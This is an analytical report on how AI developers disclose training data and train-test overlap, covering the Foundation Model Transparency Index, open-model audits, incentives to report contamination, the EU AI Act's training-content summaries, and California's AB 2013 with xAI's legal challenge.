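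The 2025 paper also compares individual answers, which avoids the problem of averages. It gives these examples of companies that disclosed less than they had a year earlier:

| Company | Subject | Answer in 2024 | Answer in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Size of training data | 1.2 trillion tokens | None |
| OpenAI | Provider of computing power | Microsoft Azure | None |
| Amazon | How it handles new versions | Numbered versions, with notice to customers | Says it doesn't disclose this for its Nova models |
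| Meta | Training hardware | 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips | 7.38 million hours on H100 chips, without the number of chips |
| Mistral | Open weights | Yes | No |

Some of these losses are more serious than others. AI21's is the clearest, because nobody outside the company can easily work out how much data it used. OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft was well known, so readers lost little beyond official confirmation. Meta's new answer is arguably more useful than its old one, since chip-hours give a better idea of how much computing a model took than the number of chips does. Mistral changed its flagship product from a model anyone could download in 2024 to one that only Mistral could distribute in 2025.

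OpenAI also became less open about how it enforces its usage rules. In 2024 it pointed to the GPT-4 system card, which described automated classifiers, human reviewers and penalties ranging from a warning to a ban. The system card for o3, its flagship in 2025, contained little more than a line about the model refusing to generate some images. Meta didn't publish a technical report for Llama 4. It lost points for no longer describing the model's training stages, their objectives or the instructions it gave to people who created data.

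The old information is still online in most of these cases, but the companies didn't provide the equivalent for their new models. Disclosing something for one release doesn't commit a developer to disclosing it for the next.

In 2024, AI21 Labs and Writer both published their models' carbon emissions for the first time while taking part in the index. Only Writer continued to do so in 2025, when it earned every point on computing power, including the one for emissions. AI21 gave no figures for its training emissions, energy or total computing power, and wrote instead that its cloud providers had sustainability programs. It also gave less detail about its hardware. It had previously listed 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google chips, but now said it had used about 1,500 processors, roughly 60% of them from Nvidia.

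### Training data in all three editions

Companies have disclosed little about training data in every edition. In 2023 they earned 20% of the points on the main data questions. That rose to 34% in 2024, but six of the 14 developers still earned at most two of the ten points. Only the StarCoder group earned points for disclosing its data's copyright status, licenses and creators, and whether the data contained personal information.

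Scores for data access fell from 20% to 7% between the index's first two editions, while scores for every other group of questions rose. This suggests that companies were much more willing to describe their data than to give others access to it. It doesn't prove that any company withdrew access, because the two editions covered different sets of companies.

The 2025 edition divided most of the data questions into two new groups. Companies earned 31% of the points for describing how they acquired their data and 15% for describing its properties, such as its size and mix of languages. IBM had a large effect on both figures. The other 12 companies earned only five of the 60 available points on the properties of their data, four of them for disclosing its size.

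Some acquisition questions are much easier to answer than others. In Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, Meta earned a point for saying it used public and licensed data as well as information from its own products, such as public posts on Facebook and Instagram. People may want to know this about their posts, but it doesn't help anyone judge Llama 4's benchmark scores. AI21 Labs earned 11 of the 12 acquisition points but none of the five for data properties.

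The index can't yet show a trend in the reporting of train-test overlap because only one edition has included a question about it. Every company scored zero on that question, and a second edition that repeated it would show whether a zero shared by all of them puts pressure on any to report overlap.

### IBM, Meta and the companies in the middle

IBM scored 4 points higher than Meta in 2024 and 64 points higher in 2025. IBM gained in all three parts of the index: 12 points on the resources that went into its model, 6 on the model itself and 13 on its use. Meta lost 8, 13 and 8 points in the same three parts. Mistral lost all 15 of its points on resources and another 22 across the other two parts.

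Open weights don't explain this. IBM's flagship model went from closed in 2024 to open in 2025, and Mistral's went from open to closed. Both companies' scores fit the idea that companies with open models disclose more. But AI21 Labs also switched to an open model, and its score fell by nine points. Meta's flagship was open in both years, so openness can't explain the change in its score. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of the best-known developers of open models, scored only 26 and 32.

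Meta has since become even less open. *Life After Llama* reports that the company abandoned its open-weights strategy with a later model, Muse Spark, and did not disclose the model's size, architecture, training data or training methods.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle in 2025, from 31 to 46. All five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on AI safety, but the index team knows of no evidence that the forum coordinates their answers. A simpler explanation is that large companies earn points for the usage rules, terms of service and safety documents their lawyers and policy staff already write, but lose points by keeping valuable training methods secret.

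Anthropic, for example, earned 3 of the 34 points for data, computing power and other resources, and 43 of the 66 for everything else. A company with that pattern is unlikely to finish last, but it can't come near the top without disclosing things it regards as secret. Some of the cluster may therefore result from the questions in the index rather than from any company aiming for a particular rank.

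The companies also got similar results on individual questions. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 questions, and Amazon and Google did on 82. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which don't belong to the forum, matched on 88. Companies that publish similar kinds of documents will tend to pass and fail the same questions, so these matches are weak evidence of coordination.

### Other explanations for the scores

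A company's score depends heavily on whether it wrote its own report. The seven companies that did so in 2025 averaged 54, and the six that left it to the index's team averaged 25. On 20 of the 34 questions about resources, only companies that wrote their own reports earned any points.

Some of this gap exists because open companies are more likely to volunteer to write a report. To gauge how much, the team looked at six questions that a company can pass only by releasing something public, such as model weights or terms of use. Companies that wrote their own reports passed 77% of these questions on average, and the others passed 58%. The gap on the full index was much larger, at 54% to 25%. So the volunteers were probably more open to begin with, but a good part of their lead seems to have come from writing the report. This comparison is rough, since the six questions may be easier than most.

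Business customers are another plausible influence. Some companies told the team in 2024 that they were taking part because customers had asked about the transparency of their products. In 2025 the four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, compared with 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. But customer demand explains which companies scored highest better than it explains why scores changed, since Amazon and AI21 Labs both sell mainly to businesses and both lost points. Customers can also get answers privately, and some companies said they told customers much more than they could tell the public.

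Competition and copyright lawsuits give companies strong reasons to hide their data and computing power, but they explain the rest of the decline much less well. Meta lost more points on questions about the model itself than on those about resources, and it's hard to see what legal risk OpenAI would avoid by no longer describing how it enforces its rules. The 2025 paper connects these losses to AI's shift from a research field to a commercial market. When a company stops writing research papers about its models, it stops disclosing many harmless details as well as sensitive ones.

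Before the index's 2024 edition, the White House and the G7 had both issued voluntary codes that called on developers to publish transparency reports. Some companies may have been preparing material for those reports anyway and sent it to Stanford as well.

Some evidence from 2025 also points to the index's own influence. The team says its questions led several companies to disclose for the first time how they prevent theft of their models' weights. An earlier study had found that, of 16 companies that promised the US government they would protect their weights, 11 had published nothing about how they did so by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies earned the point for disclosing this. The two lists of companies differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Google and Anthropic were among the eight, although both had cited security as a reason for not answering other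 questions.

The team also sees the high scores of IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs as evidence that an index can improve companies' behavior. They may be, but all three companies chose to take part and had business customers to impress, and one had scored higher the year before. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that the index gets companies to disclose things they were willing to publish but hadn't got around to publishing. Many companies are unwilling to publish information about their training data, and two years of low scores seem to have changed very little there.

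### How to test the index's effect

Nine questions stayed the same, and nine companies answered them in both 2024 and 2025, giving 81 pairs of answers. The team could count how many answers changed in each direction, which would measure the trend more fairly than the average score because the questions are the same. The sample is small, though, and the companies' models and reporting methods still differ.

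It could also use only public information to score both the companies that take part and those that refuse. If disclosure rose at the same rate in both groups, the index would probably not be the cause. This design is close to that of the face recognition study, but adds a first-year score for the comparison group. Its weakness is that companies choose which group they are in.

An experiment could avoid that by assigning questions at random. Suppose the team wrote 150 new questions and divided them into three groups of 50, with a different random split for each company:

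| Group | What the team does |
|---|---|
| A | Asks the company the questions and publishes its scores |
| B | Asks the questions but publishes no scores |
| C | Doesn't ask, and keeps the questions to itself |

After a year, the team would search each company's public documents for answers to all 150. Then

effect of asking = share answered in B − share answered in C

effect of publishing scores = share answered in A − share answered in B

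If companies had answered 45% of the questions in group A, 40% in B and 30% in C, asking would have added 10 percentage points and public scoring another 5. Lawsuits, customers and competition would affect all three groups alike, because every company has questions in each.

With 13 companies, each group would have 650 company-question pairs. If about 40% of these had answers, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 5 percentage points, so the experiment could detect a moderate effect but might miss a small one. It would also tend to underestimate the effect, because a company that writes a longer system card because of the questions in group A may answer some in group C too, and it may prepare for any question it sees the team ask a rival.

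The main drawback is that companies would receive public scores on different questions, which would make the ranking less clear. The team might reasonably decide that a clear ranking does more good than a clean experiment. Without such an experiment, though, it will become harder to identify the index's effect. EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the index's data questions follow the EU's template. If scores on those questions rise in the next edition, the law may well be the reason.

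## What developers report about overlap when nothing compels them

Nine of the 30 developers in the 2024 audit had publicly disclosed enough about train-test overlap to pass. In 2025, none of the 13 companies in the index earned the point for train-test overlap, although four of them (OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Writer) had passed the audit.

The count of 13 is slightly unfair because it includes the image company Midjourney, which had no capability test scores for an overlap figure to explain. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the other 12 companies had published results from capability tests, so the fairer count is none out of 12.

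### Less information or a stricter rule

Between the audit and the index, the companies released new models and the rule for passing became stricter. Applying each rule to both the old and new disclosures helps separate the effects of these two changes.

| Company | Older model, audit's rule | Older model, index's rule | Newer model, audit's rule | Newer model, index's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
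| OpenAI | Pass | Fail (6 of 8 tests) | Fail (nothing disclosed) | Fail |
| Meta | Pass | Fail (some tests missing) | Probably fail | Fail |
| Alibaba | Pass | Fail (8 of 14 tests) | Unclear | Fail |
| Writer | Pass | Probably pass | Fail (no figures) | Fail |

Three of the four developers would have failed the index's rule even with their old disclosures. But OpenAI and Writer would also have failed the audit's easier rule with their new disclosures, so those two actually disclose less than before.

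In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI's entire answer on train-test overlap for o3 is "Not disclosed". OpenAI also quotes o3's scores in the report, including 71% on SWE-bench Verified and an average of 88.8% on MMLU in 13 languages. For GPT-4, it had published an overlap figure for MMLU. Overlap figures for both tests would have been useful to readers of the o3 results, especially for SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI later found that models had memorized fixes.

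Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report* quotes the company Writer as having "evaluated train-test overlap using n-gram matching", with a link to the script from Zhang and colleagues. This closely follows the first sentence of the sample answer that the index team gave to companies, but Writer left out the percentages that the sample goes on to list for each test. The scorers gave Writer zero because it had disclosed the method but not the amount of overlap.

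Writer disclosed other details in the same report, saying that its model has 456 billion parameters and cost $7–8 million to build. It also added information to several other answers, including a link to its benchmark results, but did not change its answer on train-test overlap. It may have had overlap figures it preferred not to publish, or it may not have had figures for all eight benchmarks it listed.

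The evidence on the other two companies is weaker. Meta put its overlap figures for Llama 3.1 in a technical report, but it published no such report for Llama 4. Alibaba published a technical report for Qwen 3, and Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* quotes it on the model's 36 trillion tokens of training text. A zero could mean that Qwen 3 came with overlap figures for some tests or for none.

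The index's rule is also broader than the original proposal. Zhang and colleagues ask for overlap figures only on public tests, whereas the index's rule covers every capability evaluation a company reports, including tests it wrote itself and never released. The company has to report the overlap even for a new, unpublished test, where it may well be zero.

### An audit of 41 open models

Islam and Zaman tested the stricter rule more cleanly, because they applied it to some of the same models that had passed the audit. For their October 2026 study, they scored 41 entries from 17 model families, such as Llama, Qwen and OLMo, on the 24 index questions about pretraining. An entry is one model, or several sizes that share a report.

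The study covers general-purpose text models that outsiders can use and whose developers had published a technical report, with two exceptions for models documented in equivalent detail. The search ended on August 29, 2026. All the models have at least open weights, so the study does not include Claude, Gemini, or OpenAI's GPT-4 and later models.

ChatGPT extracted the evidence and proposed a score of one or zero for each question. Both authors then checked every decision against the sources. The second to check could see the first's work, so they don't report an agreement rate for independent readers. An entry earned a point if any model in it qualified. Information from an older model's report counted only if the developer had said it still applied to the newer model.

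None of the 41 entries earned the point for train-test overlap. The average score was 8.9 out of 24. Entries with only open weights averaged 5.2, and those with open training data averaged 16.1.

Four of the models that scored zero had passed the audit in 2024: Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Pythia and OLMo. Since the models are the same, the rule change is by far the most likely reason their results differ.

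Islam and Zaman gave Llama 3.1 zero because some results were missing and Meta had not covered every capability evaluation it reported, though they accept that it described an 8-gram method and gave results for important benchmarks. Alibaba's figures for Qwen2 fall short in the same way. Pythia and OLMo earned nothing because developers must publish the overlap themselves to earn credit, and releasing the data doesn't count.

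That last result is hard to defend as a measure of how much the public can find out, because anyone can search Pythia's training data for any test, which is better than having the developer's figures. The study's scores for whether outsiders have direct access to the data are similarly odd. All 41 got zero, including models whose data anyone can download, apparently because the rule requires a named outside organization.

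The zero on overlap means that no developer had published a complete set of figures. Islam and Zaman say this doesn't contradict the evidence of useful partial reporting. The finding about complete reporting is probably sound, because requiring a technical report should have favored the better-documented models, and a single missing test is enough to justify a zero.

The other scores help show what developers are comfortable publishing. Of the 41 entries, 37 earned the point for disclosing the size of their data, and 28 for explaining why they processed it as they did. Even among the 27 with only open weights, 14 did the latter. Developers often describe how they cleaned their data without reporting how much test data remained in it.

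Meta's later Llama reports are less specific about data sources than its first. The original Llama report named seven sources and gave the share of each, such as 67% from Common Crawl and 4.5% from GitHub. The Llama 2 report described only a new mix of publicly available sources. The Llama 3.1 report gave four broad categories, with half the data in "general knowledge", but explained the cleaning methods much more fully. The three reports' total scores were 10, 6 and 8. The first report is the most useful for checking overlap, because outsiders can search a public dataset once they know its name.

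Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases across all the families. The score fell in 11 pairs, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's models scored 6 three times in a row and then 5, 4 and 3. A developer that documents one model well often documents the next less well, although these comparisons don't show that anyone withdrew a document, and some pairs contain quite different kinds of model.

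### Filters without figures

Among recent models, developers' accounts of overlap range from nothing to the full data.

| Developer and model | What it has disclosed about overlap |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | Its filters and their thresholds, and a failure on AIME |
| OpenAI, o3 | Nothing |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | The kinds of filter it used, but not how much overlap remained |
| DeepSeek, V4-Flash | No complete set of figures |
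| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3.5 | Its thresholds for removing post-training prompts |
| AI2, Olmo 3 | All the training data, its filtering program and the errors in the first version |

Anthropic has become more open. The index recorded "Not disclosed" for Claude 4, but later in 2025, with Claude Opus 4.5, the company explained how its filters worked and where they had failed. Meta and Alibaba have become less open. According to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, Alibaba has not released open weights for its top models since late 2025, and it did not disclose the training data or methods for Qwen3.7-Max. Meta disclosed neither for Muse Spark, yet *Life After Llama* lists the scores the company reported on HealthBench Hard, a set of medical questions, and DeepSearchQA, which tests web research.

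A description of filters is useful, but it can't replace an overlap figure. In their audit, Zhang and colleagues treated filtering as an implicit report of zero overlap, which is true only of the kind of overlap the filter detects. If a developer removes every document that shares a 13-gram with a test and then searches the rest for shared 13-grams, a working program will report 0% even if paraphrases remain, as they did for AIME in Claude's training data. To find what its filter missed, a developer has to measure the remaining overlap with a different or looser method.

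The most informative recent disclosures are voluntary accounts of particular failures. Anthropic published the AIME case, AI2 published the mistakes in its own program, and OpenAI published examples of its model recalling details of SWE-bench Verified tasks. But developers choose which failures to describe, and readers can't use the AIME case to judge the other tests in the same document.

Anyone can search Olmo 3's open training data for test examples, but most people who look at a score won't. A short table of overlap figures from AI2 would still be useful, and outsiders could check it against the data.

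### The shared protocol

Few developers adopted the protocol for measuring overlap by running a public program on private data. Zhang and colleagues name Writer, Meta and Cohere among those that showed interest.

Interested developers didn't always produce results. One ran only an early version of the search, which recorded whether each question had any match, and the researchers have not managed to have it rerun. Another shared the matching n-grams themselves. This took more trust but saved the developer work, because the researchers could calculate new measures on their own, while a developer that shares less may have to rerun the search each time the method changes.

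Zhang and colleagues attribute the low uptake to a "lack of incentives to promote transparency". This is their interpretation, not a finding from surveying developers, but it is plausible because a developer that took part would use staff time and computing power, and at best its published score would stay the same.

They also mention the more mundane obstacle that training now has many stages and datasets, and a company may not have good internal records of them all. Such a company would have to reconstruct what it had trained on before it could run anyone's program.

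### Whether reporting can only hurt

A developer that reports train-test overlap does extra work to produce a report that can only lower its score. If that were the whole explanation, companies would publish the facts that make their models look good and withhold those that invite doubt. The 2025 index results fit this fairly well.

| What the company disclosed | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
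| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating all its capability tests | 2 |
| Overlap for all its capability tests | 0 |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* points out that good capability results help to sell a model, while results on risks could expose a company to lawsuits. The fourth row is the most informative, because releasing prompts takes little work compared with searching trillions of words, so effort alone would not explain why only two companies did it. But the all-or-nothing rule lowers this number too. OpenAI had released code and prompts for many public benchmarks, but Stanford CRFM gave it zero on that question because they didn't cover all of its tests.

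Open-data developers can't be hiding their overlap, because anyone can calculate it from the data. All 14 of their entries in Islam and Zaman's study also lacked a complete set of figures, probably because producing them takes work and nobody expects it. These developers also have less need to publish figures that others can calculate. IBM, which did not earn the point despite its openness about data, is a similar case. Developers may therefore leave out figures without trying to conceal anything.

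Alibaba and Writer published unflattering figures for the audit when they would otherwise have received a public score of zero. Writer was asked again for the 2025 index and gave no figures, although that meant a zero on the question. The difference may be that overlap was the audit's only subject but just one of 100 questions on the index, where Writer scored 72 without the figures.

An overlap report can raise a score as well as lower it. GPT-4 did better on the LSAT after OpenAI removed the questions that had matches in the training data. More importantly, a developer with little overlap should want people to know, because that makes its score more believable.

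Economists have a well-known argument that nearly all developers should disclose even when nothing compels them. If four developers have overlaps of 1%, 5%, 10% and 24% with a test and none reports it, a sensible reader assumes the average, 10%, for each. The first two therefore gain by publishing. Once they do, the reader assumes 17% for the other two, so the third gains by publishing too, and the reader can then infer the fourth's overlap from its silence.

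In practice this hasn't happened, and the example suggests why. Readers would have to think worse of a developer that stays silent, but most leaderboards and news stories give only the score. Readers would also need figures they can compare and check, which isn't yet possible when the data is private.

The case for disclosure looks stronger once somebody accuses a company of cheating. Zhang and colleagues mention that OpenAI faced such accusations, which it denied, over o3's results on ARC-AGI, the first of ARC Prize's reasoning tests. Critics also alleged that Llama 4's training data contained benchmark answers. In both cases, a detailed overlap report prepared before the accusation would have given the company a better response than a denial. But a report that nobody could verify wouldn't have persuaded a determined critic, and the Llama 4 allegations did not make Meta more open. According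 to *Life After Llama*, Meta's first new model after the allegations and a reorganization of its AI labs was Muse Spark.

On balance, the incentive explanation is right about its main point, that developers gain very little by reporting overlap. It is less convincing if it means that developers know their overlap is high and are hiding it. Some may be, but many probably never calculated a full set of figures because no one whose opinion mattered to them had asked.

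### What others could ask for

If developers don't report train-test overlap because they face no consequences for leaving it out, someone other than a government could impose them. The groups that could do this have very different amounts of power over the companies.

Academic conferences could require overlap figures from authors who report scores for a model they trained. This would resemble how researchers came to expect confidence intervals from each other without a law. But it would mostly reach academics and open developers, because companies usually publish system cards on their own websites and don't need a conference to accept them. Authors who test another company's model could only write "unknown". That would still be better than saying nothing, because readers would see how many published results depend on data that nobody outside the company has examined.

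Owners of private tests have more power, because a company can't get a score without them. ARC Prize already makes companies agree to conditions on data retention. An owner who publishes a whole test loses this power, since anyone can download it and quote a result. An owner who publishes only half could still bargain by refusing to run the private half until the developer reports how much its training data overlaps with the public half. Comparing the two scores would then show whether the model did suspiciously well on the public questions. But an important company might refuse, and a benchmark without the best-known models soon loses its audience.

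Business customers can ask about train-test overlap in their contracts. A hospital or bank that chooses a model for its score on a medical or financial test has good reason to ask how much of that test was in the training data. There is little sign so far that customers have made companies publish the answer. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to businesses were the most open on average, but none of them earned the point for reporting overlap.

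Developers may be telling customers about overlap privately. Stanford CRFM records that Writer planned to give customers a technical report on its model's risks under a nondisclosure agreement, and a company could disclose overlap the same way. That would help the customer but not the public, unless the contract also required publication. A large customer can also test the model on its own documents, which tells it more about its needs than any correction to a public score.

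Leaderboards are probably the best place to start, because many of them don't need the developer's cooperation. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, for example, ran its own test of Muse Spark on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. A firm like this could add a column for overlap, marked "not reported" where the developer had given no figure, and a sortable column for the score on the clean subset.

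This would change developers' incentives. In the earlier example, Model A leads Model B by 75% to 72%, but 20% of the test was in A's training data and none of it was in B's. On an ordinary leaderboard, B ranks second and its developer has no way to show that it should rank higher. With the extra columns, B's developer could report 0% overlap and a clean score of 72%. A's developer would then have to report its own clean score of 70% or leave a conspicuous blank.

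For the columns to be fair, the leaderboard would have to specify the search method and the stages of training it covers. The script from Zhang and colleagues could serve as a first version, and Writer has shown that one run can cover 27 tests. An auditor would still have to check that a developer had searched all of its data, and a company that doesn't want an audit can leave the column blank and keep its place on the leaderboard.

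## Whether disclosure laws would fill the gap

If developers gain little by reporting overlap and hardly anyone insists on it, the remaining option is to require it by law. A law covers companies that would decline Stanford's invitation to take part in the index. It applies to every new model, so a company can't disclose something for one release and omit it for the next. It also makes an unflattering figure less damaging to publish, because competitors have to publish theirs too.

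The EU and California require developers to publish information about their training data. Neither requires overlap statistics or enough detail for outsiders to calculate them for a typical commercial model.

### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content, using an official template. The requirement covers both open and closed models. It has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones.

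The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training, including post-training, but the level of detail depends on where the data came from.

| Kind of data | What the developer must state |
|---|---|
| All text | Which of three size ranges it falls in: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more |
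| Public datasets | The name of each large one, with a link, and a general description of the rest |
| Licensed data | Whether it has any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names only if they are already publicly known |
| Web pages it crawled | The crawler's name, the collection period, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| User data | Whether it used any, and from which products |
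| Synthetic data | Which models generated it |

The template has no field for train-test overlap. It also lets a developer train on an entire benchmark without naming it, because only large public datasets must be named, and a dataset counts as large only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type. If a developer's public text datasets total 10 trillion tokens, the threshold is 300 billion tokens. MMLU's 14,042 questions, at roughly 100 tokens each, total about 1.4 million.

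The list of domains wouldn't help much either. It might show that a crawler had visited GitHub, but not which files it collected. Outsiders could estimate overlap only for a model trained mostly on named public datasets, which they can download and search.

One required field, the latest date on which the developer collected training data, does help with interpreting benchmark scores, because a model can't have trained on a test written after that date. Lau and colleagues could have used such dates for Kimi-k2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

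The Commission left out finer detail on purpose. The Act's preamble calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" and not "technically detailed", whose main purpose is to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. The Commission also wanted to protect trade secrets, so developers don't have to disclose the exact mix of their data.

### What regulators can see

Regulators can see more than the public. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice fill in a form on how they obtained, selected and cleaned their training data. The Commission's AI Office can request the completed form, but the public doesn't see it. The form has no field for overlap figures. For the most powerful models, signatories also send the office reports on risks and safety tests.

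Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce these rules. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) lists the Office's powers to demand documents, run its own evaluations and require corrections. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* says they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The office could probably ask for records of train-test overlap if it needed them to judge a developer's safety tests, but it wouldn't have to share them with anyone comparing benchmark scores.

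### What companies have published in the EU

Large developers mostly ignored the duty until the AI Office could enforce it. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries in January 2026 and found four, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that Microsoft had not labeled as a summary. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. In March they made the same complaint in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), an article for the news site Tech Policy Press.

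Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggests that each company was waiting for another to publish first, and that the companies may also have been reluctant to admit that they all train on essentially the same public data.

The number of summaries then rose quickly. The research group behind the January search had found 39 by early August, and AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running list, had 80 by early December. All six of the missing companies had published at least one, as had Microsoft and Nvidia, which declined to take part in the 2025 index. Meta had published one for Muse Spark, which it first released without disclosing the training data. Some of the increase is due to new models and more thorough searching, but the timing suggests that the prospect of fines also contributed.

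The lab also has a preliminary list of 46 models that seem to need a summary but don't have one. It includes IBM's Granite 4.2 and Writer's Palmyra X6, although IBM and Writer had the two highest scores in the 2025 index.

Blankvoort and colleagues grade a summary by scoring up to 242 items as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, giving more weight to the important ones. They give one grade for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and another for usefulness (whether people can find and understand it).

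| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

These grades mostly measure how well a company filled in the template. Bria AI got a B+ and an A for an image model trained only on licensed data, and the template requires companies to disclose very little about licensed data. A good grade therefore doesn't mean that outsiders could search the training data for test questions.

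OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and names one public dataset, Common Crawl, but does not specify which of its many crawls OpenAI used. The choice of crawl matters because a test can appear in one crawl but not in an earlier one, as happened with AIME-2024.

The template requires a list of domains, but OpenAI gives categories such as "legal and government resources". The template's question about licensed data offers only yes and no, but OpenAI added a third box, "Other", ticked it, and described its partnerships in general terms. It does disclose that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 generated some of the training data, so GPT-6 Astra could have been trained on test questions that those models had memorized.

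OpenAI states that its training data includes "some data collected no later than 6 August 2026", which doesn't strictly rule out later data. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that Anthropic uses similar wording, that Google covers whole families of models with a single document, and that no developer had named the specific websites it crawls.

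The smaller, more open developers did better. Hugging Face's summary scored 96% for transparency on its public datasets, so a reader who doubts one of SmolLM3's scores can at least start by searching those datasets.

### California's AB 2013

California's *Civil Code section 3111* applies to generative AI systems available to the public in the state, whether free or paid. A developer must post documentation on its website before releasing or substantially modifying a system. The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets, covering at least 12 items. For systems released since the start of 2022, the first deadline was January 1, 2026.

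| Subject | Items the summary must cover |
|---|---|
| Origin | Sources or owners; whether the developer bought or licensed the data; whether it used synthetic data |
| Size and type | Number of data points, in ranges if necessary; types of data points |
| Legal status | Whether the data includes copyrighted, trademarked or patented material; personal information; aggregate consumer information |
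| Purpose and processing | How the data serves the system's purpose; any cleaning or modification, and the reason for it |
| Dates | When the developer collected the data; when it first used the data |

The item on cleaning comes closest to covering overlap. Removing test questions is a form of cleaning, so a developer that does this should arguably mention it. But the developer doesn't have to name the tests, describe its matching rule or report how much overlap remained. Without the datasets, nobody could calculate the overlap from the other 11 items.

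The law firm Perkins Coie explains that "developer" covers both a system's original maker and anyone who substantially modifies it for public use. *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal, 2026) points out that a company that fine-tunes someone else's model may therefore have to publish too. The law exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and those built for national security and available only to federal bodies.

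Section 3111 sets no fine. Sharron and colleagues discuss possible enforcement through California's Unfair Competition Law, a general law against unlawful business practices, and Frankfurt Kurnit's *Countdown to Jan. 1, 2026* warns of private lawsuits. These risks are a weaker deterrent than the EU's fines, which are set as a percentage of turnover.

The first disclosures under California's statute were brief. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic had described their data in broad terms and withheld dataset-specific details. Since the statute requires only a high-level summary, both companies may well have complied.

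### Lists of data and the decisions behind them

Longer lists might not solve the problem. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that knowing what is in a dataset does little to explain why the developer included it or how anyone could contest that choice. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run web crawlers, but outsiders don't know what determines which pages the crawlers collect. Research on crawlers suggests that page selection can favor older, well-linked, English-language sites.

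Orr is mainly concerned with bias and accountability, so his argument applies only partly to benchmarks. Anyone with the complete data can search it for a test without knowing why each document is there. But when the data is closed, readers depend on the developer's decisions about which tests to filter out and how closely a document must match a test to be removed. They would also want to know whether the developer chose its data mixture to maximize an MMLU score. Neither law requires a developer to explain these choices.

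### xAI's challenge to the California law

xAI sued California's attorney general on December 29, 2025, and published a short disclosure the next day. In January it asked a federal court to block enforcement while the case continued. Its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) makes three arguments:

- The law takes xAI's trade secrets without compensation, because competitors could use details of its datasets to copy or improve on its models.
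- It forces xAI to speak, in violation of the First Amendment.
- It is too vague about which datasets it covers and how much detail developers must give.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the request on March 4, 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). He accepted that a dataset could in theory be a trade secret but found that xAI had argued in generalities. It had not alleged that its own datasets or cleaning methods were unusual, and it conceded in its complaint that many AI companies use some of the same datasets. On vagueness, he noted that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty.

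The free-speech claim came closer to succeeding. The judge found that the law probably regulates commercial speech, because it gives people information about a product they might use. California therefore has to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary, a test that is easier for the state to meet than the one xAI wanted. The judge thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning, but xAI needed to show that it was likely to win.

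xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It argued that the only interest California had put forward was "consumer curiosity", which isn't enough to justify compelled speech, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). In a brief supporting California, described in the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the free-speech institute argued for a relaxed standard when a law makes companies give accurate information about their products. The court heard the case on November 18, 2026, and had not published a decision by November 28, as Popular AI (2026) reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

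In its case against California's law, xAI argues that consumers are "far more interested in evaluating how a model performs" than in technical details of its data. That is probably true, but it is also a good argument for publishing overlap statistics, which help people judge whether a reported performance figure is reliable. Several AI researchers and two policy groups told the Ninth Circuit that leaving training data undisclosed can conceal "benchmark contamination" (quoted in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law*, 2026). They are right, but a company can still conceal contamination while complying fully with California's law.

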